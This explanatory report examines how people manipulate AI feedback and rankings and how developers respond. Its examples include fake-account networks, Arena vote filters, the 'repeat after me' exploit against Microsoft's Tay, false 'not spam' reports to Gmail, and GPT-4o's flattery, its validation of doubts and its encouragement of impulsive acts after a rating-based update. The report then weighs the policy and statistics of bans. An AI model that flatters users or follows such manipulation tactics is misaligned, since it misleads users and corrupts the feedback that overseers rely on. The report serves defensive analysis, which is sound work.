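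At five counted ratings per account, 20,000 accounts could supply 100,000 ratings, compared with 1,000 in the largest attack in the MIT experiment on financial headlines. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used these accounts to give dishonest ratings, so the case shows only that determined groups can get around limits on accounts. The network made money by reselling access to Claude, whereas the ratings alone would have to justify the cost of an account opened only to give five of them. But whoever runs such a network could add ratings to its other traffic at very little extra cost.

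Anthropic found the accounts by looking for links between them. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most often. A developer collecting feedback could likewise tighten checks only where fake accounts are common.

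### What identity checks ask of honest users

Identity checks are spreading in AI products for other reasons. In 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government-issued photo ID and a selfie, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic said this would apply in a "small number of cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. Persona, which runs the checks, also provides age checks for ChatGPT. Anthropic said the checks were meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with the law. These purposes might extend to dishonest ratings, but Anthropic did not mention ratings when listing them.

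The checks exclude some honest people. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting to replace a lost passport may be unable to pass. Others will refuse for privacy reasons. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users feared the company would store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona holds the images and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. That limits who has the data, but users still have to trust both companies.

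Most people would find an identity check a lot to ask just to press a thumbs-up button. If the checks deter more honest raters than dishonest ones, they could even make the problem worse. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 honest ratings on a subject and 200 dishonest ones. If checks drive away 90% of the honest raters, but the attacker pays for 40 verified accounts and still submits all 200 ratings, the dishonest share rises from 2% to 17%.

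A lighter option is to require older accounts. TTS Arena, a site where visitors compare computer-generated voices, requires voters to have had an account with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for at least 30 days. This wait is another form of Friedman and Resnick's dues, and it means an attacker has to plan a month ahead or buy old accounts. Honest newcomers have to wait too, but they don't have to show identification.

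TTS Arena's *Voting* also explains that a vote changes the public ratings only if the visitor used a random line of text from the site without editing it. This rule makes it harder for attackers to write prompts that reveal which model is which, but it also means the ratings don't reflect the text visitors would choose themselves.

### What Arena does now

Arena has continued to add filters since the two studies. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns in September 2025. In January 2026 it extended its removal of duplicate votes to images and video, and applied its other filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal a model's identity. The January changes barely affected the rankings. This could mean there was little manipulation to remove, or that the filters missed it.

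Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) forbids "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes", paid votes, automated access and multiple accounts. It also says that some features require registration, but not whether voting is one of them. The FAQ tells visitors they can vote as often as they like, so they can't tell how many votes would be excessive.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated rigging on the live site. Both studies used offline copies to avoid corrupting the real rankings, and the site's operators knew of no attempts at the time of Huang, Nasr and colleagues' study. Arena's changelog lists none between August 2025 and October 2026, but it records updates rather than incidents. An anonymous forum user's claim to have moved the ranking and won thousands of dollars by betting on it remains unconfirmed. A successful attacker might leave no obvious trace if most of their votes matched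 the public ranking.

### How votes differ from training ratings

Attacking a leaderboard is harder than attacking training in one way, because voters don't know which model wrote the answers they are judging. Someone who rates answers in ChatGPT knows that ChatGPT wrote them, so they don't need software to identify the model, and they don't have to wait for it to appear.

However, a leaderboard shows attackers much more about how they are doing. They know how the site calculates its scores, can see the results, and can use the public ranking to imitate normal voters. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the site also releases some of its voting data so that outsiders can check the rankings. In Min and colleagues' most realistic test, this kind of data helped the attacker. An AI developer doesn't have to publish such data.

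A leaderboard is also much easier to repair than a trained model. If Arena finds bad votes, it can delete them and recalculate the scores. It did something similar in July 2026, when it updated one model's scores on several leaderboards to count only votes from 1 July onwards. Deleting a rating from a training set doesn't remove its effect from a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to go back to an earlier version or train again, so it has more reason than Arena to stop bad ratings before they are used.

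An AI developer has one advantage over a public voting site because most of its users already have accounts, often with months of activity and a payment method. It can use these records to decide whose ratings to count without asking anyone for an identity document. If the developer wants stronger proof of identity, it can ask only the people who want their ratings to affect the shared model. Anyone who refuses would lose that influence but could keep using the chatbot.

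## What developers did when live systems were manipulated

The attacks on Chatbot Arena in those two studies used offline copies, but Microsoft and Google have faced attacks on live products. In 2016 a group of internet users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. In late 2017 and early 2018, spammers sent Gmail masses of false reports to skew its spam filter. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. That problem looked similar, but there is no sign that the ratings behind it were dishonest.

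### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter and two messaging apps. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft trained it on anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians, and planned for it to pick up more language from its conversations. Tay would therefore learn from what people wrote to it rather than how they rated its replies, which potentially gave users more control than a thumbs-up button would. In the MIT experiments, an attacker who could write training examples succeeded almost twice as often as one who could only rate answers.

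Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the attack on Tay from posts on the message board 4chan for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread about Tay appeared at 11:00 on launch day, and for hours users tried to provoke the bot with little effect. At about 16:50 somebody discovered that if a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever the user sent next. Instructions were on 4chan five minutes later.

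Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours. The Washington Post reported in *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) that Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst of them. Microsoft then took the bot offline. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised. He said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability that Microsoft had missed through a "critical oversight", but didn't say what the vulnerability was.

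If Tay only repeated what people dictated, rather than learning from them, Microsoft's mistake was leaving in a bad feature, and discounting or capping feedback would not have helped. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a security blog post, supports this reading. It examined tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and found that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the offensive ones. Attackers often shared a screenshot of only the last message, which made it look as if Tay had come up with the words itself.

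Users didn't dictate all of Tay's offensive replies. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum gives this reply as an example of Tay repeating language it had absorbed from trolls. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also records that Tay learned such language and used it unprompted with innocent users. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* gave the same explanation at the time.

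The Gervais reply is weak evidence of learning, because Tay could have produced it from the data it started with. Thomas thought it looked like an ordinary mistake by a program that strings related words together. Better evidence would be Tay using a phrase that trolls had dictated in a later conversation with somebody else. On Exploring Possibility Space, Thomas first wrote that this had happened, then looked for examples, found none and withdrew the claim. Trolls also tried for hours without success before anyone found "repeat after me", which suggests that Tay wasn't learning quickly from what people said. But Thomas had no access to Tay's code. Most of the worst tweets were probably dictated, and there is no proof that the attackers changed what Tay said to anyone else.

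The flyingpenguin post criticised Microsoft for shutting Tay down instead of fixing it. If "repeat after me" was the main cause, Microsoft could perhaps have removed only that function. But Tay was sending 100 tweets a minute, so it made sense to stop the bot first and look for the cause afterwards. Nobody needed Tay for work, so honest users lost little.

Microsoft may also have punished some of the attackers. The Root's *How Social Media Turned Microsoft’s Teen Chatbot, ‘Tay,’ Into a Nazi-Loving Racist* reported that the company had blocked users who sent hateful messages, but the Washington Post, BuzzFeed News and IEEE Spectrum don't mention this. Blocking would have been a slow remedy, since anyone who read the instructions on 4chan could take a blocked user's place.

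Tay came back online only once, when Microsoft accidentally released it during testing a week later. Its successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion, and left the conversation if a user kept pressing. This made a similar incident less likely, but it also prevented people with an honest interest in those subjects from discussing them with Zo.

An unverified comment that Thomas found on a programmers' forum describes a clearer case of learning in a much smaller system. According to the comment, a developer's chatbot became racist a day or two after launch, and the developer used the logs to trace the change to one hostile user. The developer left the bot running to see whether it would recover. After a few months of conversations with other people, it was much less racist but still relapsed occasionally.

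### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's users can report that a message in their spam folder isn't spam, and these reports help to train the filter. A spammer who controls enough accounts can report their own spam as legitimate, hoping the filter will let similar messages through. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that the company regularly saw advanced spammer groups try this, including at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

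These campaigns are much more like feedback manipulation on a chatbot than the attack on Tay was, because the spammers misused a button meant for honest evaluations.

Spammers had used the method for years. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes how spammers took over large numbers of webmail accounts and used them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Bursztein doesn't say whether the later campaigns against Gmail also used stolen accounts, but developers should consider the possibility when choosing a penalty. Banning a stolen account takes it away from the victim of the theft, while discounting its reports does the owner almost no harm.

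Stolen accounts also get round some of the defences that work against new fake ones. They may be years old, with a normal history and a real person's payment details, so a minimum account age or an identity check at sign-up wouldn't stop them. A developer would have to notice that an old account was suddenly being used differently.

Bursztein recommends preventing a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. A developer can cap the number of examples from each user, or give each further report from the same user less weight. Suppose the first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. Ten reports from one account then count as about 2.9, and 1,000 count as about 7.5. Unlike a strict cap, this method gives every report some weight. But a spammer who spreads the 1,000 reports evenly over 100 accounts gets a total weight of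 about 293, so the method still depends on accounts being hard to get. Bursztein notes that industry-wide rate limits have helped create a busy black market in accounts.

He also recommends two checks before a new filter goes live. One is to run the old and new filters on the same messages and see how much their results differ. The other is to test the new filter on a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify accurately.

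All of this is general advice. The abstract of Bursztein's talk *How to Successfully Harness Machine Learning to Combat Fraud and Abuse* says it includes examples of how Google handles such problems, so Gmail probably uses similar methods. But Bursztein doesn't say which defences Google used against the four campaigns, whether any of them affected the filter, or whether Google penalised the accounts. His account is good evidence that organised groups give live systems false feedback on a large scale, but it doesn't show which response works.

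Bursztein also warns that Google had seen "countless cases" in which attackers gave fake approval to somebody else's legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get an innocent person penalised. An AI developer could face the same trick. If a thousand suspicious ratings praise one brand of headphones, the maker may have bought them, or a competitor may have posted them to get the developer to stop the model from mentioning the brand. The developer can safely discount the ratings in both cases, but would need other evidence before acting against the maker.

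### GPT-4o and honest approval

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its second post about the incident, OpenAI says the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback likely made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company doesn't say how much of the effect came from the ratings.

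A made-up example shows how adding ratings as a new training signal can push a model towards flattery, even if the old signal doesn't change. Suppose the old signal gives a candid answer a score of 0.7 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the old signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's combined score is 0.7 − 0.1w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w. The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.25. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the old signal still gives the candid one a higher score.

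According to OpenAI, the resulting model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It had done well in the company's automated tests and in a user trial. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

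The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. This reduced much of the harm within hours. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so switching it off, as Microsoft did with Tay, would have been far more disruptive.

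Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions users who rated dishonestly. Penalising users would have made no more sense here than penalising Williams and colleagues' simulated users, who also rated sincerely. Capping each person's ratings wouldn't have helped much either, because if most users slightly prefer flattery, the total still favours it when each of them rates only once. The fault was in how OpenAI used the ratings, and OpenAI had to correct that itself.

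In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might also make manipulation harder, since manipulators would have to keep fake accounts active and apparently satisfied for longer. OpenAI also planned to let users choose from several default personalities and give feedback that would directly affect their own conversations. People who like flattery could then get more of it without imposing it on everyone else.

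For future releases, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good. OpenAI made these plans within days of the failure, so its posts are not evidence of how well it has kept to them. The rollback also didn't solve the underlying problem. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

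### Withdrawal, reweighting and checks

A developer can withdraw a model without knowing what went wrong or who was responsible. Microsoft and OpenAI both acted before publishing a full explanation. Withdrawal works best when the developer can return to a version known to be good. If manipulators have influenced a model gradually over several versions, the previous one will have much of the same problem. A developer can guard against this by keeping older versions and records of which feedback went into each.

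Reweighting deals with the cause only if the developer has identified the right signal. It can also discard useful information. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer who responded to sycophancy by ignoring all ratings would miss many ordinary faults. Reweighting also requires another round of training before users notice any difference.

Checks before release can prevent the harm altogether. A good test would detect sycophancy in a model whether honest users or a thousand fake accounts had caused it. This is a big advantage over filters that try to identify liars, because a false alarm delays the release without accusing an honest user of lying.

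Like Cursor's coding tests, though, any such check can miss a change that nobody thought to test for. This matters more for a chatbot, which people can ask about anything, than for a spam filter, which makes one kind of decision.

Comparing the old and new versions on real prompts catches some changes that nobody anticipated. But if manipulators plant a claim about a product that comes up in one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of never mentioning the product. The developer would do better to use the feedback to choose what to test. If a little-discussed subject suddenly attracts many one-sided ratings, the developer can ask both versions a few hundred questions about it before release and have someone check the answers that changed. None of these companies describes doing this, but it would focus testing on the subjects with the fewest honest ratings.

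OpenAI said it might add an early test phase for people who volunteer to give feedback. Volunteers may notice problems that staff miss, but manipulators can volunteer too, and each person has more influence in a small trial. Fifty fake accounts would be a negligible share of millions of users, but 5% of a trial with 1,000. Choosing participants at random from established accounts would make this kind of manipulation harder.

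The three responses therefore suit different stages, and a developer can use all of them. Meta planned a similar approach for BlenderBot 3, filtering by user and retraining in large batches, which leaves time for checks. A developer who updates a model every few hours has to rely more on automatic tests and on quickly restoring an earlier version.

### What the public record leaves out

None of these cases includes a confirmed penalty against someone for rating a language model dishonestly. Outsiders would hear about only a small part of any such manipulation or punishment, so these cases don't show that the manipulation is rare or that companies never punish it.

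A company may not detect the manipulation. Successful dishonest ratings make an answer look popular, and a team that sees rising approval has little reason to investigate. A company that detects it may prefer to keep quiet, because publicity could embarrass the company and show attackers which methods had failed. Bursztein advises developers to reveal as little as possible to people probing a system, and says that Gmail's filter includes some "secret techniques". A company may also record the case as another kind of abuse. If it bans a network for running fake accounts, it might not mention that the accounts had been rating answers.

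A year without public reports of groups manipulating chatbots through ratings would be only weak evidence that nobody had tried. Suppose ten groups do this in a year, companies detect a fifth of them, and companies disclose a tenth of the cases they detect. Each group then has a 2% chance of appearing in a public report, so the chance that none of the ten appears is about 82% (0.98^10). The absence of reports would be stronger evidence if companies regularly published how they look for dishonest ratings and how many they find.

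The cases that become famous are also unusual. Tay's attackers wanted an audience and spread the evidence themselves, while a seller who had got a chatbot to recommend their headphones would hide it. GPT-4o's flattery affected so many people that it was obvious within days. How fast Microsoft and OpenAI reacted is therefore a poor guide to how fast a company would react to quiet manipulation of a narrow subject, which might go unnoticed for as long as the manipulators were careful.

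Systems that run without trouble get little attention, which skews the record in the other direction as well. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had released bots similar to Tay in China and Japan and had never seen anything like what happened to Tay. Microsoft hoped to repeat the success of the Chinese bot, XiaoIce. XiaoIce's record may have made Tay look safer than it was, since a bot that nobody has organised to attack will seem well defended. For the same reason, AI developers should be cautious about assuming that their systems are safe because their feedback data have shown no sign of manipulation so far.

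## Bans: company rules, enforcement figures and wrongful cases

AI companies ban millions of accounts a year, but there is no public record of a ban for rating a chatbot dishonestly. Outsiders have to use the companies' written rules and their handling of other abuse to infer how they would treat feedback manipulation.

### What the rules cover

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company can warn users, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects that they have broken a rule. The written standard was higher earlier in 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, preserves a version under which Anthropic could act if it learned of a violation. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026 and added "warn" and "limit" to the list of penalties. A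 limit could be quite mild, since Anthropic might, for example, stop an account from rating answers without restricting the rest of the service.

Anthropic's policy lists several ways to abuse the platform, including jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), evading a ban with another account, and coordinating malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection. The list doesn't mention dishonest ratings. The ban on interfering with guardrails might cover someone who rewarded compliance to wear down a model's refusals, but that would be a broad reading. Anthropic also forbids using its products to manipulate the sources that AI systems draw on, for instance with networks of supposedly independent websites. A headphone seller who had Claude write fake review sites for their product would break that rule, but probably no explicit rule covers a seller who gives fake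 thumbs-ups from a single account.

Neither OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) nor its *Service terms* (2026) mentions dishonest ratings. The closest rule forbids interfering with or disrupting the company's services. OpenAI's *Advertising terms* are more specific, barring advertisers from generating "fraudulent, repetitive, or otherwise invalid clicks, impressions, queries". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers attempts to get around abuse protections and safety filters but doesn't mention ratings either.

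Microsoft comes closest to banning manipulative feedback. The code of conduct in its Services Agreement forbids users from creating fake accounts or manipulating its services to "affect rankings, ratings, or comments" (Microsoft, 2025). Separate terms apply this code to its chatbot, Copilot (Microsoft, 2025). The agreement changed in September 2026, but Microsoft (2026) does not list any change to the code among the notable ones. The clause also mentions play counts, so Microsoft probably had public scores in mind, such as an app's rating in a store. It is unclear whether the clause covers a private thumbs-up on a Copilot answer.

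SpaceXSI (2026), which makes the chatbot Grok, forbids "manipulating" its service, models or algorithms. Read literally, this covers dishonest ratings, but the word appears in a list of offences such as copying and reverse engineering. Arena, the voting site, is the only one of these companies that explicitly forbids bad-faith votes.

The developers also differ in how sure they say they must be before acting, and in what a user can lose. The next table draws on the policies above, OpenAI's help page about warnings and suspensions, and Google's support page about enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

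| Developer | When it may penalise a user | What the user can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It suspects a violation | Speed, some features, or all access |
| OpenAI | It determines that the user broke the rules or could cause harm | Access for a time, or the account |
| Google | It confirms repeated violations | Use of its AI products, of the Google account, or both |
| Microsoft | At its sole discretion, without notice | Copilot, and potentially every other Microsoft service |
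| SpaceXSI | The user breaks a rule (no standard of proof given) | The account |

The first four invite users to appeal or ask for a review.

### Is general wording fair notice?

A rule gives fair notice if people can tell beforehand that it covers what they are about to do. Companies have good reasons to keep some rules general. They can't foresee every kind of abuse, and a detailed list would show manipulators what it left out. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found that catch-all clauses were common. These clauses typically forbid anything that breaks the law or impedes the developer's operations, so a policy can cover harms it doesn't list.

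Someone who opens 40 accounts to praise one brand of headphones has little reason to be surprised by a ban, since rules against fake or coordinated accounts are common and easy to understand. But a ban for "disrupting" the service would shock someone with one real account who marks down refusals they privately think are correct. OpenAI's terms let the company use feedback without restriction or payment but don't require the feedback to be sincere, so a user could reasonably think they may press the thumbs buttons as they like.

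General wording is therefore enough to justify banning fake accounts, but a developer should give a real user notice, in the form of a warning, before imposing anything worse for dishonest ratings. Discounting ratings needs no such notice, because users have no claim to influence the model. Under Microsoft's Copilot terms, for example, the company decides whether to use what people submit.

Developers could settle the matter by adding a sentence like Arena's to their terms. They might forbid ratings that don't reflect the user's real opinion and are meant to change the model's answers to other people. Without the second condition, the rule would also cover someone who pressed a button as a joke. Klyman thinks a clear policy can discourage misuse even when enforcement is patchy, since most people aren't bad actors and will follow it. This probably applies more to pranksters and annoyed customers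 than to sellers.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals for banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The two rows in between come from its August 2025 and January 2026 updates (Anthropic, 2025, 2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
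|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both rose about eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It may have made more mistakes, perhaps in one bad batch, or started reviewing appeals more carefully or more leniently.

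The 10.6% is not an error rate (the share of all bans that fell on innocent people), because 96.5% of banned accounts never appealed. Many of their owners were surely guilty. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some innocent people may not have known they could appeal, or may have switched to a competitor instead. Reviewers also make mistakes in both directions, and they may restore a guilty user's account as a second chance. An appeal that succeeds in January may also concern a ban from the previous period.

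The estimated error rate depends heavily on how many wrongly banned users appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. Suppose that reviewers restore only innocent users. If half of all wrongly banned users appeal and 80% of them succeed, 42,000 reversals imply 42,000 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9% of the total. If only a tenth appeal and half of those succeed, there were 840,000 wrongful bans, or 7.4%. Anthropic could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans in the same way it reviews appeals.

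The totals cover bans for every cause, including opening an account from an unsupported country. Anthropic doesn't break them down, so they don't show how many people, if any, lost an account over their ratings. The two 2025 updates mention only violations of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 updates add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Part of the increase may therefore come from counting more kinds of ban.

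One large developer's bans averaged 63,000 a day in the first half of 2026, so software almost certainly made most of the decisions. At that scale, even a very accurate detector would ban many innocent people.

### From a flag to a penalty

Suppose 100,000 people rate a chatbot's answers and 1% of them are manipulators. A detector that catches 90% of the manipulators and wrongly flags 1% of the honest raters would flag 900 of the 1,000 manipulators and 990 of the 99,000 honest raters. Most of the people it flags would be innocent, even though it is right about 99% of honest raters, because honest raters far outnumber manipulators.

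The chance that a flagged user is guilty is 900 / 1,890, or 48%. If only one rater in 1,000 were a manipulator, the same detector would flag 90 guilty people and 999 innocent ones, and the chance would fall to 8%. To work out how likely a flagged user is to be guilty, a developer therefore needs an estimate of how common manipulation is as well as the detector's accuracy. It might get that estimate by investigating a random sample of accounts in depth.

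Whether 48% is enough depends on the penalty. Let p be the chance that a flagged user is guilty, B the benefit of penalising a guilty user, and C the cost of penalising an innocent one. Penalising a flagged user brings an average gain of pB and an average loss of (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the developer should act if

p > C / (B + C)

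The values in the next table are made up. They are for a developer who always discounts a flagged user's feedback first, so the benefits of a warning and a ban are only what each adds to discounting.

| Response | Cost if innocent (C) | Benefit if guilty (B) | Act if p is above | Net result for all 1,890 flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 1 | 5 | 17% | +3,510 |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% | +630 |
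| Ban | 200 | 2 | 99% | −196,200 |

The same flag therefore justifies discounting, barely justifies a warning, and falls far short of justifying a ban. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. With 990 innocent people flagged for every 900 guilty ones, banning everyone flagged would be worthwhile only if a correct ban did more good than a wrongful ban did harm. That is hard to believe when discounting has already dealt with the ratings. The filters in the SafetyMix experiments had a similar precision, between about 50% and 70%.

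With the same number of manipulators and the same rate of catching them, p would reach 99% only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than nine honest users, or about one in 11,000. Requiring a second piece of evidence is more realistic. If a second test were equally accurate and independent of the first, 810 manipulators and about ten honest users would fail both, which brings p to almost 99%. But if both tests measure disagreement with other users, an honest person with unusual tastes who fails the first will often fail the second. If half of the honest users who fail the first test also fail the second, 495 of them remain and p is only 62%. The second piece of evidence should therefore be of a different kind, such as a payment card shared with 30 other accounts.

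People can also review the flags. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about threats of violence, that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context because automated systems may miss intent. At ten minutes each, 1,890 flags would take 315 hours to review, which is manageable for a large company. But intent is harder to judge from a list of thumbs-ups than from a written threat. Review would help most when the rater had also written comments or discussed the plan with the chatbot.

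Appeals reduce the harm of a wrongful ban, but the threshold for banning stays high. Suppose a wrongful ban does 200 units of harm, or 20 if a quick appeal restores the account, and half of innocent users get their accounts back. The average harm is then 110, and the threshold falls only from 99% to 98%. Even if every innocent user won their appeal, the threshold would still be 91%.

The harm done by a wrongful ban also varies between accounts. Banning an account opened yesterday and used only for rating does little damage even if the owner is honest. With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 2, the threshold is 33%, so the 48% flag would be enough. The same evidence would be far too weak for banning an account with three years of work in it. This is harsh on newcomers, who would be penalized on weaker evidence than established users, but a developer could limit the unfairness by suspending new accounts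 until their owners verify them.

A company that applies the rule but counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low, because the user bears most of C while the company gets most of B. Some people would also object to the calculation itself, because they think nobody should lose an account for something they didn't do, however much the company gains. In the formula, this objection amounts to a very large C, which rules out bans unless the company is nearly certain that the user manipulated the model, but still allows it to discount the user's feedback.

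### Wrongful bans and lost customers

Anthropic's 42,000 reversed bans are the best public evidence that AI companies ban people and later decide they shouldn't have. The harm to users is known mainly from their own reports, which nobody has checked and which rarely include the company's side. None of the cases below involved ratings.

In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber wrote that a mistaken ban had left their work "completely stalled". They had sent screen recordings to the support team and were still waiting for an answer ten days after the ban.

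PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, collected complaints in February 2026 from people who paid Anthropic up to $200 a month. One said that Anthropic had banned them just after they renewed for a year, and that they had only built an app to track their usage. A post accusing the company of treating paying customers "like criminals" had more than 370,000 views. An Anthropic employee replied that having several subscriptions was not against the rules and that enforcement was aimed at people who resold access. The employee didn't explain the users' cases in the reply, and the users may have left out something important.

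No AI Lockout, a campaign that calls itself student-led, began after one family's experience. It says Anthropic banned the founder's father, a paying customer in California, over unspecified suspicious signals. He appealed and sent several follow-up emails over three to four weeks, but no human replied. Anthropic finally told him that he had violated the Usage Policy, again without details. Since Anthropic upheld the ban, outsiders can't tell whether it was wrongful. The campaign asks for clear reasons, human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data and a way to regain banned accounts.

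Companies already meet some of these demands. The campaign says the father couldn't view or export his old conversations, but Anthropic now tells banned users on its help page that they can log in to export their data, with some restrictions depending on the violation. It also warns that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal. OpenAI says it tells users why it is closing their account and, for some violations, first warns them and gives them a chance to stop. This is an improvement on 2023, when, according to Klyman, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification.

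There seem to be no public figures on how much business AI companies lose through wrongful bans. A customer who pays $200 a month is worth $2,400 a year, so losing 50 of them would cost $120,000 a year. Other customers may also leave after reading the complaints. Competitors are ready to take them. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes how OpenAI courted heavy users when Anthropic restricted the use of outside tools on its subscriptions. Those customers were unhappy about limits that applied to everyone, and a ban gives a person much more reason to leave. A company may well lose more by wrongly banning a good customer than it gains by banning somebody whose ratings it already ignores.

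### Deterrence and replacement accounts

The main argument for bans is that they discourage people from trying to manipulate models. Discounting manipulative feedback does not discourage them if they risk nothing and can try again.

A banned manipulator loses only what the account was worth to them. If an account with a phone number costs $1, as assumed earlier, a 90% chance of a ban is an expected loss of 90 cents. For someone who would pay $500 to keep their own account, even a 1% chance is an expected loss of $5. Bans therefore deter people who would cheat from their real accounts, such as pranksters and annoyed customers, much better than they deter sellers with disposable ones. A warning might be enough for most of the first group. Honest users may also stop giving a thumbs-down if they think too many could get them banned.

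Developers can make bans more effective by linking accounts. OpenAI says that when it bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. If finding one of 40 linked accounts gets all of them banned, the manipulator loses $40 instead of $1. But people in one household or office may share an internet connection or a payment card, so a single mistake can get several innocent users banned.

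Google and Microsoft can impose even heavier penalties, because theirs can extend beyond the AI product. A user whose Microsoft account is closed can lose purchases and any remaining balance, and Microsoft deletes their content or separates it from the account. This would frighten anyone who keeps their email and photos there, but a manipulator would use a fresh account with nothing in it. The heaviest losses would therefore fall on real users, guilty or not. If C rises from 200 to 1,000 in the earlier example, the threshold for a ban rises to 99.8%.

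For stolen accounts, a temporary suspension is better than a ban. If Microsoft reasonably suspects that someone other than the owner is using an account fraudulently, it can suspend the account until the owner reclaims it.

Bans make most sense against networks of fake accounts, partly because the developer can prove its case with facts that a reviewer can check, such as shared payment details, identical timing and bulk sign-ups. The rules against fake accounts are already clear, and the developer can ban a network for coordination without judging anyone's opinion of an answer. A ban also stops those accounts from causing other kinds of trouble, even if their owner later opens new ones.

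### Protecting researchers

Rules that deter manipulators can also deter people who study manipulation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation, and SpaceXSI makes exceptions only for official testers and people with its written consent. Google says it may make exceptions for scientific or educational purposes, but a researcher can't be sure of getting one.

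At least one user has reported being banned after critical research. Reid Southen investigated the image generator Midjourney and published what he found. According to VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, he said that the company banned him within eight hours and then twice more, which cost him nearly $300 in total. The bans evidently didn't keep him out for long.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed two commitments for AI companies. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The first is a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second is a technical safe harbour, which would stop the company from suspending their accounts. Researchers need both, because a company that promises not to sue them could still interrupt their work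 by suspending their accounts.

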